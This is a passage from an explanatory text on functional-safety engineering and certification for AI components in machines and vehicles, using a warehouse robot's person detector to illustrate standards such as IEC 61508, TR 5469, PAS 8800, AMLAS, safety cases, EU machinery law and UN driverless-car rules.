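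A second kind of sensor can help more, because it has different weaknesses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 10,000 for the entire approach, and the robot meets 20 people an hour. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is low enough for SIL 2. But if 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the lidar, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for SIL 1. A plastic strip curtain could hide someone from both sensors, and both could miss a kneeling person if their training sets came from the same contractor, whose staff never labelled people on their knees.

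Testers would find it hard to prove that the two sensors rarely miss the same person. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in a million encounters, they would need 3 million encounters in which it never happened, or 150,000 hours of driving.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it gives advice and sets no requirements. It sorts AI by its role in safety and by how far existing standards can deal with it. The role determines the usage level:

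| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions | A person detector that commands a protective stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network that warns a technician of scanner wear |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that decides automatically | An assistant that writes the stop decision's code |
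| B2 | A development tool for a function that does not | An assistant that writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect | A planner whose bad routes trigger more protective stops |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect | A forecast of next week's orders |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains the technology classes. Developers can build and review a class I system with existing functional-safety techniques. These techniques are only partly sufficient for class II and do not work for class III. A simple formula fitted to braking tests could be class I, since physics explains why speed and load affect the stopping distance. The person detector is class II at best.

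For systems that existing standards do not fully cover, ISO/IEC divides the work into three stages: gathering data, deriving a model from it, and running the model. At each stage, developers choose the properties the system needs, such as robustness to poor light, and set acceptance criteria for them. ISO/IEC also warns about models that keep learning in service, because their behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

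Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI forecasts how the gas will spread so that operators can act before it reaches a flammable concentration. A conventional emergency shutdown acts at that concentration whatever the forecast, so a wrong forecast can't block it. The system could arguably be classed as level C, because a falsely reassuring forecast could delay the operators and make the shutdown necessary more often.

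### What the next standards will require

The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps to design or verify safety functions. Developers will use it together with a functional-safety standard. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and gives specific detail on machine learning.

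The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

This delay could affect the third edition of IEC 61508, whose 2025 drafts were inconsistent about AI. The draft of Part 1 applied the standard to class I software, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. The draft of Part 3 listed classes I, II and III without that condition. But its foreword limited the AI content to references to outside guidance, so a developer of a class III system would have found little there to follow.

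The public summaries of the texts that went to the final vote in November 2026 do not settle which classes of AI the new edition covers. IEC describes Part 1 as clarifying AI by software technology class and referring to external guidance, but does not name the classes. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 contains no requirements on AI. It mentions an annex on "data driven systems", but the headings of that annex in the 2025 draft concern configurable parameters, not machine learning. Until IEC publishes the standard, robot makers would be wise to assume the narrower scope in the Part 1 draft. If the final text keeps that wording, developers of class II systems may have to wait for TS 22440 before they can fully apply the new edition.

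### PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Car makers have more guidance. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 for AI malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies in AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* rates PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but finds that the standards together do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

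The AI safety lifecycle in PAS 8800 starts after the hazard analysis, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover. Developers refine the AI system's safety requirements into measurable ones. They choose an architecture, prepare data, train and test the model, and analyse its errors, repeating steps as needed. After release they collect field data and periodically re-evaluate the safety argument. A retrained model needs new validation and approval before it goes into cars.

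Data has its own lifecycle, which runs from a safety analysis of the dataset through requirements, design, collection and checking to maintenance. In the safety analysis, developers look for ways bad data could hurt someone. For example, if labelers skip pedestrians in photographs whose legs are hidden behind parked cars, the network may learn to ignore such pedestrians. The developers could then require labels for partly hidden people, have a second person check a sample of the labels, and compare the dataset with the streets where the cars will drive.

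ISO concedes that it cannot give detailed requirements for every use because applications differ and the technology changes quickly. Each project must therefore write its own assurance argument, using measurements and reasoning to explain why the remaining risk is low enough. This is sensible, but two companies can follow PAS 8800 and accept very different miss rates.

ISO is now turning the specification into a series of full standards. It registered one part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, as a new project on 7 October 2026. This part will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add details for specific methods such as machine learning.

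### AMLAS applied to the robot's person detector

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, breaks an assurance argument for a learned component into steps, each with its own evidence. The warehouse robot's developers could use it to argue that the camera system will detect a worker sitting on the edge of a rack with both feet above the scanner's beam.

Engineers start with the detector's role in the whole robot. Suppose staff often pick goods from low racks, and the robot meets someone in this position once every 100 hours. To keep missed stops below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the detector must miss fewer than one such person in 10,000. It must also detect them from far enough away for the robot to stop. If detection takes up to four frames, or 0.4 s, and the controller and brakes take another 0.22 s, the formula for detection distance gives 4.3 m, or 4.8 m with the usual 0.5 m margin.

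The detector must then find any person within 4.8 m in no more than four frames, with at most one miss in 10,000 encounters. It must do this in every posture and light level found in the warehouse, with up to half the body hidden. The evidence for this step is the calculation and a review in which safety engineers confirm that a detector meeting these requirements would protect the worker.

AMLAS sets four kinds of requirement for the data. It must be relevant, so the photographs should come from the height of the robot's camera. It must be complete, so it should cover all 360 combinations of five postures, four light levels, six kinds of clothing and three degrees of concealment. The labels must be accurate, and the dataset needs enough examples of rare cases. The team records where the data came from, has some labels checked, and justifies any gaps. It also splits the data into one set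 for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers never see.

During training, the developers log the models they try and their reasons for choosing the final one. They might, for example, reject a larger network that misses fewer people but takes too long to process each frame. Salay and colleagues point out that training the same network again can give a different result, so an assessor needs the log to know which version the evidence describes.

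A separate team then verifies the model with the unseen data. By the 3/λ rule, 30,000 encounters without a miss support a miss rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. With two misses, the same number of encounters would support only a rate below one in 4,800, and the detector would fail. Consecutive frames from the same encounter do not count as separate tests.

A detector that misses no one in 30,000 encounters may still perform poorly in some conditions. If the encounters are spread evenly across the 360 combinations, each combination has only 83. No misses in 83 encounters shows only that the miss rate for that combination is below 3.6%. The detector could miss one in 30 people lying down in dim light without the team noticing. It makes sense to collect more data for the most dangerous or difficult combinations.

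Deployment can invalidate some of this work because engineers often round the network's numbers to make it run faster, which can change its outputs. They therefore repeat the verification tests on the robot's own computer, then drive the complete robot towards dummies on racks. They also add checks for a dirty lens or a frozen image, and log the detector's mistakes in service.

AMLAS sets out what engineers have to argue, but not how much evidence is enough. The limit of one miss in 10,000 came from an estimate of how often people sit on racks, and applying AMLAS cannot improve that estimate.

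### What proofs about a network establish

Mathematical proof works best for small networks with simple inputs. Reluplex, a verification tool that Salay and colleagues cite, is one example. In 2017, its developers applied it to 45 networks that give advice on avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has five input numbers and 300 neurons (small calculating units), each either active or inactive. That makes about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the tool can rule out most of them in large groups. It could prove, for instance, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" within a given range of situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

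Nobody can state "a person is ahead" as a rule about pixels, so proofs about image networks usually establish the weaker property that small changes to a given picture do not change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did this for photographs in 1,000 categories in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For 49% of the photographs, their network gave the right answer with a statistical guarantee that no change up to a fixed size would alter it. Carlini and colleagues raised this share to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022).

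The permitted change, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, amounts to only a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A person who turns sideways changes the picture far more. Such a guarantee is useful against sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but it provides very little evidence about whether the detector will recognise the next person.

### Networks that signal their own doubt

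Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data, so that the robot can slow down when its detector cannot be relied on. Liang, Li and Srikant (2018), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved it considerably on one benchmark of small photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, their method let through 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for an earlier method.

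That threshold still rejects 5% of familiar pictures. At ten frames a second, the robot would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row before the robot reacts would remove many of these, but correlation between frames limits the gain here too, and the robot would react later to an unfamiliar scene.

A network can also give an uncertainty with each answer. The uncertainty is well calibrated if, for example, the true value falls inside the 95% bounds 95% of the time. Flehmig and colleagues report well-calibrated forecasts of hydrogen concentration, with an average error of about 0.018 against a sensor precision of 0.01. Their data came from experiments in an open-ended rectangular channel, because they knew of no public data from inside a ship. The calibration would need to be checked again on board, since bounds that are right in the channel may be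 too narrow in a room full of pipes.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that enforces explicit limits on a network's behaviour and triggers a safe state when the network breaks them. It argues that this provides diagnostic coverage under ISO 26262. Comparing the monitor to a hardware diagnostic is a little generous, because engineers who calculate the coverage of a memory test know how memory cells fail, but nobody has a list of all the ways a person detector can be wrong. A coverage figure from 1,000 test scenes therefore applies to those scenes, and coverage may be much lower elsewhere.

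### What a certificate for an AI product covers

Public examples of a learned component with its own SIL, ASIL or PL are hard to find. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* explains that railways do not currently use AI for functions that need a higher SIL. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying the low-level calculations that run neural networks, notes that no certification body for machine-learning systems exists yet. Established certifiers can assess products that contain AI, but they have no agreed standard for grading the learned part.

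Buyers should therefore check what a certificate covers. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 allows a SIL to be applied to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A computer can have a SIL 3 certificate for its processors and memory while running a person detector that has no integrity level. The certificate is evidence that the computer will carry out the network's calculations correctly, but the network's output can still be wrong.

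### End-to-end driving and vision-language-action policies

All these methods assume a component with a definable job, such as finding people. An end-to-end driving system has no such component, because one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. A vision-language-action policy similarly turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot.

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard requires an architecture of separate units that people can understand and test. An end-to-end network may develop internal parts with distinct functions, but these emerge during training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Such a network can also need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

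The loss would be just as serious after an accident. Investigators of the Tempe crash could reconstruct how Uber's software had classified the woman and predicted her path because separate parts of the software produced those results. With an end-to-end network, they might have had only the images and the driving commands. Developers can also train such a network to list the objects it detects, but its steering may not depend on that list.

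Policies built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that robot makers adapt to their own tasks, raise further problems. The robot maker usually did not collect the original training data, so it can't search that data for gaps or show that it excludes the verification pictures. Instructions also widen the robot's range of behaviour. "Fetch the box" and "fetch the box from under the ladder" involve different hazards, and nobody can analyse every possible instruction in advance.

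A good argument for these systems is that hand-designed interfaces throw information away. If a detector reports only "person, 4 m ahead", the planner has no way to take into account that the person is looking at a phone. An end-to-end system could use that clue, so it may be safer on average even though it is harder to inspect. Its developers would have to show that it is safer through very long testing, or put the safety requirement on an independent monitor, such as the filter on the learned robot arm described earlier.

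### Whether AI belongs inside the safety function

Many safety engineers would keep AI out of safety-related systems. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that IEC 61508 advises against AI from SIL 2 upwards because AI can make software less predictable and harder to test or check against its specification. Like the Analog Devices post, the paper reads the standard's entry on fault correction as covering AI in general. It finds similar restrictions in standards for railways, machinery, nuclear plants and aircraft, and regards ISO 26262 as an exception only because that standard does not mention AI.

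Keeping AI out of the safety function has a large practical advantage because an assessor can judge the function with existing methods. On a robot that moves at walking pace and has a good scanner, such a function can protect most of the people the robot will meet.

The opposing view is that some hazards can't be handled without learned components. To pass a busy pavement at normal speed, a driverless car has to recognise people and predict what they will do, and conventional programs are poor at both. Salay and colleagues therefore want standards to relax the demand for a complete specification where nobody can write one, and to require fault tolerance in return. In the warehouse, a rule against AI would make the stop function easier to certify, but the function would then not protect the worker on the rack.

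The disagreement is smaller when the learned component has to do less. The scanner already protects people whose feet are on the floor. In a warehouse where someone sits on a rack in the robot's way only once in 10,000 hours, the camera can miss one such person in 100 and still keep missed stops at 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, the strict end of SIL 1, and 300 staged encounters without a miss would support that figure at 95% confidence. But the claim holds only for that warehouse. If the same robot moves to the warehouse where someone sits in its way every 100 hours, it could fail to stop for someone every 10,000 hours.

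## Assembling the safety case and having it assessed

The warehouse robot's maker now has a hazard analysis, failure-rate calculations, test reports and perhaps one or two proofs. None of these by itself establishes that the robot is safe enough to drive among people. A safety case connects them in a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a pedestrian". Evidence consists of facts that a reader can trust, such as measured stopping distances. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, is enough to support the claim.

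A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. If the robot hits a dummy in a trial, the claim may be false. If nobody calibrated the measuring equipment, the evidence may be wrong. Sometimes the evidence is correct but doesn't support the claim, which is easy to miss because every document looks sound.

### A safety case for the stop function

Suppose the top claim covers warehouses with dry concrete floors where people walk at up to 1.6 m/s. In such a warehouse, the robot stops before it touches anyone walking in its path, and this function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. The maker supports the claim with five narrower ones:

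| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The 3.8 m protective field is long enough at 1.5 m/s | The detection distance formula, and 30 test stops with braking at 1.5 m/s² |
| The scanner detects anyone on foot within the field | The scanner's certificate, and tests with dark trousers |
| The software commands a stop within 100 ms | A timing analysis with a worst case of 95 ms, and 1,000 simulated breaches |
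| The hardware fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | A calculated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| The planner cannot delay or block a stop | An analysis of dependent failures |

No document is missing from the safety case, but an assessor who follows the argument down to the brake report should notice that the robot was unloaded, at 300 kg, in all 30 tests. In service it carries up to 150 kg of goods. With the same braking force, a fully loaded robot slows at only 1.0 m/s², so it has to detect people 4.5 m away, before any margins are added. The maker must lengthen the detection field to 5 m, fit stronger brakes or limit loaded robots to 1.1 m/s.

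The problem was the unstated assumption that an empty robot brakes like a full one. Repeating the tests or checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it, because the measurements were accurate and the formula was right.

Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the notation offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

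### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. Koopman led the original drafting, and it was first published in the United States in 2020. The standard requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design, a set of tests or an acceptable level of risk. It has long lists of topics that the case must address, including known pitfalls. A developer can argue that a topic does not apply but must give a reason. For the robot, these lists might prompt the maker to consider a sensor that degrades slowly or a technician who skips a maintenance step.

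UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show a claim in the safety case to be false. Suppose the case for the robot's person detector assumes that the robot encounters someone sitting on a rack in its path once every 100 hours. If the robots' logs show this happening every 20 hours, missed stops will be five times as frequent as the case allows. The maker then knows that the argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. A list of completed requirements doesn't give this warning, because every requirement was already complete when the robot shipped.

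Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes defeaters part of the safety case. Developers have to answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also limits arguments to five kinds of step:

| Step | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Concretion makes a vague claim specific | "Safe among people" becomes "stops before it touches anyone walking in its path" |
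| Substitution replaces one claim with another | Braking on the test track stands in for braking in the warehouse |
| Decomposition splits a claim | The stop function becomes the five claims above |
| Calculation derives a claim from numbers | The failure rates of the scanner, controller and brakes add up to the total |
| Evidence incorporation ties a claim to facts | The brake report shows how quickly the robot slowed |

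Developers can support a step with a side claim that explains why the step is valid. To justify the substitution above, they would have had to claim that the robots on the track weighed as much as the robots in service. They would probably have noticed the missing load while writing that claim.

Assurance 2.0 aims for confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. That is a lot to expect for a robot in a changing warehouse, and Chen and colleagues also find practical problems. The method has no standard way to divide the top claim so that nothing is left out, and maintaining a large case by hand is slow. They propose considering six factors from factory quality control (people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment) at each of three stages: requirements, testing and the period after release. The resulting grid could help a team notice a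 forgotten topic, such as training for remote staff, but filling it in doesn't prove that the case is complete.

### Confirmation bias

Developers write a safety case to show that their system is safe, which gives them a reason to collect supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Leveson made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a hazard analysis does.

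The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

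One accident can't show how common the problem is, and experiments on people who write safety cases are hard to find. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments, but bias isn't the only possible cause. More direct evidence comes from a related task, software testing. *Analyses of Factors Related to Positive Test Bias in Software Testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) found that testers favoured inputs that fitted a program's specification over inputs that might break it. People who write safety cases are probably prone to a similar bias.

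Listing defeaters is one remedy, but developers may choose doubts they already know how to answer. Chen and colleagues include confirmation bias among the problems Assurance 2.0 has not solved in practice. A stronger remedy is to have people outside the project look for defeaters, and to judge those people's work by what they find. They could, for example, spend a day in the warehouse trying to make the robot run over a dummy.

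### Independence and the assessor's work

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets the minimum independence of whoever assesses a system's development:

| Level | Minimum independence |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Another person |
| SIL 2 | Another person, or another department if the design is novel or complex |
| SIL 3 | Another department, or another organisation if the design is novel or complex |
| SIL 4 | Another organisation |

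An engineer from a different project could therefore assess the robot's SIL 2 stop function. Even at SIL 4, a large company may use its own staff if they have separate management and resources. ISO 26262 requires an assessor from outside the team at ASIL C, and at ASIL D one who is independent of the responsible department's management, resources and authority to release the product. Neither standard requires an outside certifier. IEC lists requirements on levels of independence among the changes in the third edition of IEC 61508.

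An assessor cannot read every document in a large project, so they take samples. For the robot, the assessor might pick a few hazards and follow each through to its tests, interview the engineers, watch a braking test and read the list of known defects. Version numbers are also worth checking. If the test report covers version 1.4 of the software and the factory installs version 1.6, the maker needs a reason to believe the results still apply. The assessor then recommends accepting the system, accepting it with conditions, or rejecting it.

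### What a certificate covers

Buyers often see only the certificate, and the same logo can stand for very different things:

| Certificate for | What the assessor examined | What the buyer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as the scanner | Its design, under stated assumptions about its use | Whether the robot meets those assumptions |
| A development process | The company's procedures, usually with samples of their use | Whether this product's team followed them and the result is safe |
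| A complete robot | One configuration, for a stated use | Whether the buyer's warehouse and loads match it |

The maker of a component usually doesn't know which machine the component will end up in, so its safety manual lists assumptions of use. If the scanner's certificate is valid only above freezing, it is not evidence that the robot will detect people in a cold store. ISO 26262 calls a part developed under such assumptions a "safety element out of context", and whoever builds it into a vehicle has to check that each assumption holds.

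Process certificates are the easiest to misread. A company can advertise "ISO 26262 certified" when an assessor has examined only its procedures, not its products. Component certificates can also cover less than buyers expect. A robot with a certified scanner, controller and brakes could still hit someone if its stopping distance under load is too long, because none of the three certificates covers that distance.

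### Machinery law in the European Union

A certificate of this kind is often voluntary. For most machines in Europe, the manufacturer does its own assessment of conformity with the law, signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. The manufacturer is then responsible for the machine's compliance. In third-party assessment, an organisation officially designated by a member state, called a notified body, examines the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

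The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It determines which products need a notified body:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A warehouse robot with a conventional stop function | The manufacturer |
| A device for detecting people, or a safety logic unit, sold separately | The manufacturer, if the product follows officially recognised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
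| A safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, sold separately | A notified body |
| A robot with such a system built in | A notified body, for that system only |

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a person detector qualifies if its maker trained it and then froze it before sale. On a narrow reading, the frozen detector would not need assessment by a notified body if the robot's maker built it into the robot. A company that sold the same detector separately would probably need that assessment, because no recognised standard covers the detector. That result is odd, and a robot maker would be wise to ask a notified body before relying on the narrow reading.

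Buyers can tell the two routes apart from the CE marking. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters. If there is no number, the manufacturer did the assessment itself.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for learned safety components. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation so that the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are recognised machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

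According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. A robot model that goes on sale in early 2027 may therefore face new requirements for its AI within two years.

### Driverless cars under United Nations rules

The Machinery Regulation does not cover road vehicles. Many countries instead use type approval, in which a public authority approves a model before anyone can sell it. The European Union has rules for approving fully automated vehicles, under which approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system. Because these systems are complex, the European Union also requires documentation showing that they are free of unreasonable safety risks.

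In June 2026, a United Nations forum voted for worldwide rules on self-driving cars. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted twice on identical rules because countries belong to two separate agreements. The rules cover systems that do all the driving in defined conditions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these include systems that let the driver look away but require them to take over on request.

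The new regulation under the agreement on type approval is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object within six months of the notification. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported an expected start about a month after the vote.

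The manufacturer must present a safety case and have its safety management audited. It must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The UN rules depend more on this case, safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with pass marks, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. This approach suits a technology for which nobody can list every test, but two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. Guidance on interpreting the evidence was still in draft in the summer of 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the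 rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

### Self-certification in the United States

The United States has no type approval. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can test vehicles after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and include no test of whether software can drive without a human. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, completed its safety case in April 2025 and soon began deliveries in Texas without needing federal approval for it.

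States can add requirements, and California used its permit system to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road. The United States voted for the new global rules but belongs to the agreement that doesn't involve type approval, so the rules bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA adopts them through its own procedure. According to UNECE's record from January 2026, the American delegation planned to publish the draft for public comment.

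Self-certification lets companies introduce new designs quickly, and the threat of recalls and lawsuits gives them a reason to be careful. But the regulator may not examine a design until it has hurt someone. An authority that approves cars in advance can catch some mistakes earlier, provided its staff can find the flaws in a very long safety argument.

### Changes and recalls

Like the traceability records for the software, a safety case helps engineers work out what a change affects. If the robot's maker changes the brake lining, the claims about the protective field and hardware failures need new evidence, but the timing analysis can stay as it is.

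Under the Machinery Regulation, a buyer who substantially modifies the robot takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain extra protective measures. For example, a warehouse company makes a substantial modification if it mounts an arm on the robot and has to alter the safety control system to protect people from the arm. A software change can also be substantial, because the regulation covers digital modifications.

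The regulation also requires records that investigators can use. The control system must log the safety software versions installed and keep each entry for five years after the upload. Systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must keep data on their safety decisions for a year. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also endangers people, the manufacturer must inform the authorities.

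Manufacturers of driverless cars will have similar duties under the UN rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that they must notify authorities of critical and significant occurrences. In 2021, the US regulator NHTSA began requiring reports of crashes involving automated driving.

Recalled vehicles no longer always have to go back to a workshop, because the company can often send new software over the air. This is fast, but the company still needs evidence that the fix works. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported further violations after Waymo told it about an earlier fix.

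### Safety cases that stay up to date

A conventional safety case describes the system on the day of approval. Lee and colleagues argue that this approach works for machines with fixed specifications but not for AI whose behaviour developers discover only after training. The system's owner may not control changes to it, because another company can update the underlying model without notice. If the warehouse robot interpreted spoken instructions with a supplier's language model, an update could invalidate tests that the maker had finished the day before.

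One proposal is to use software that links each claim in the safety case to current test results and field data, and updates the case as these change. Outside reviewers would check each version, and a registry would keep the approved ones so that auditors could compare them. The proposal's case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so it provides little evidence about how well the approach would work for a moving machine.

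*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft proposal that deals with robots directly, treats certification as a region of approved behaviour and conditions, and measures how far a robot has drifted from it. Drift in the robot's behaviour can lead to tighter limits, a new assessment or suspension. If the surroundings have changed instead, as in the warehouse where people now sit on racks every 20 hours, the maker has to recertify the robot or revise the conditions in which it may work.

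A bad reading restricts the robot only after it recurs or a check of the data confirms it. Otherwise, repeated sensor faults would gradually reduce what a long-serving robot was allowed to do. Every confirmed failure becomes a mandatory test at the next certification. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure drift as a single number, so the monitoring depends on substitutes such as task performance and sensor logs. Someone has to choose those substitutes and their limits, and a hazard that affects none of them will not trigger a review.
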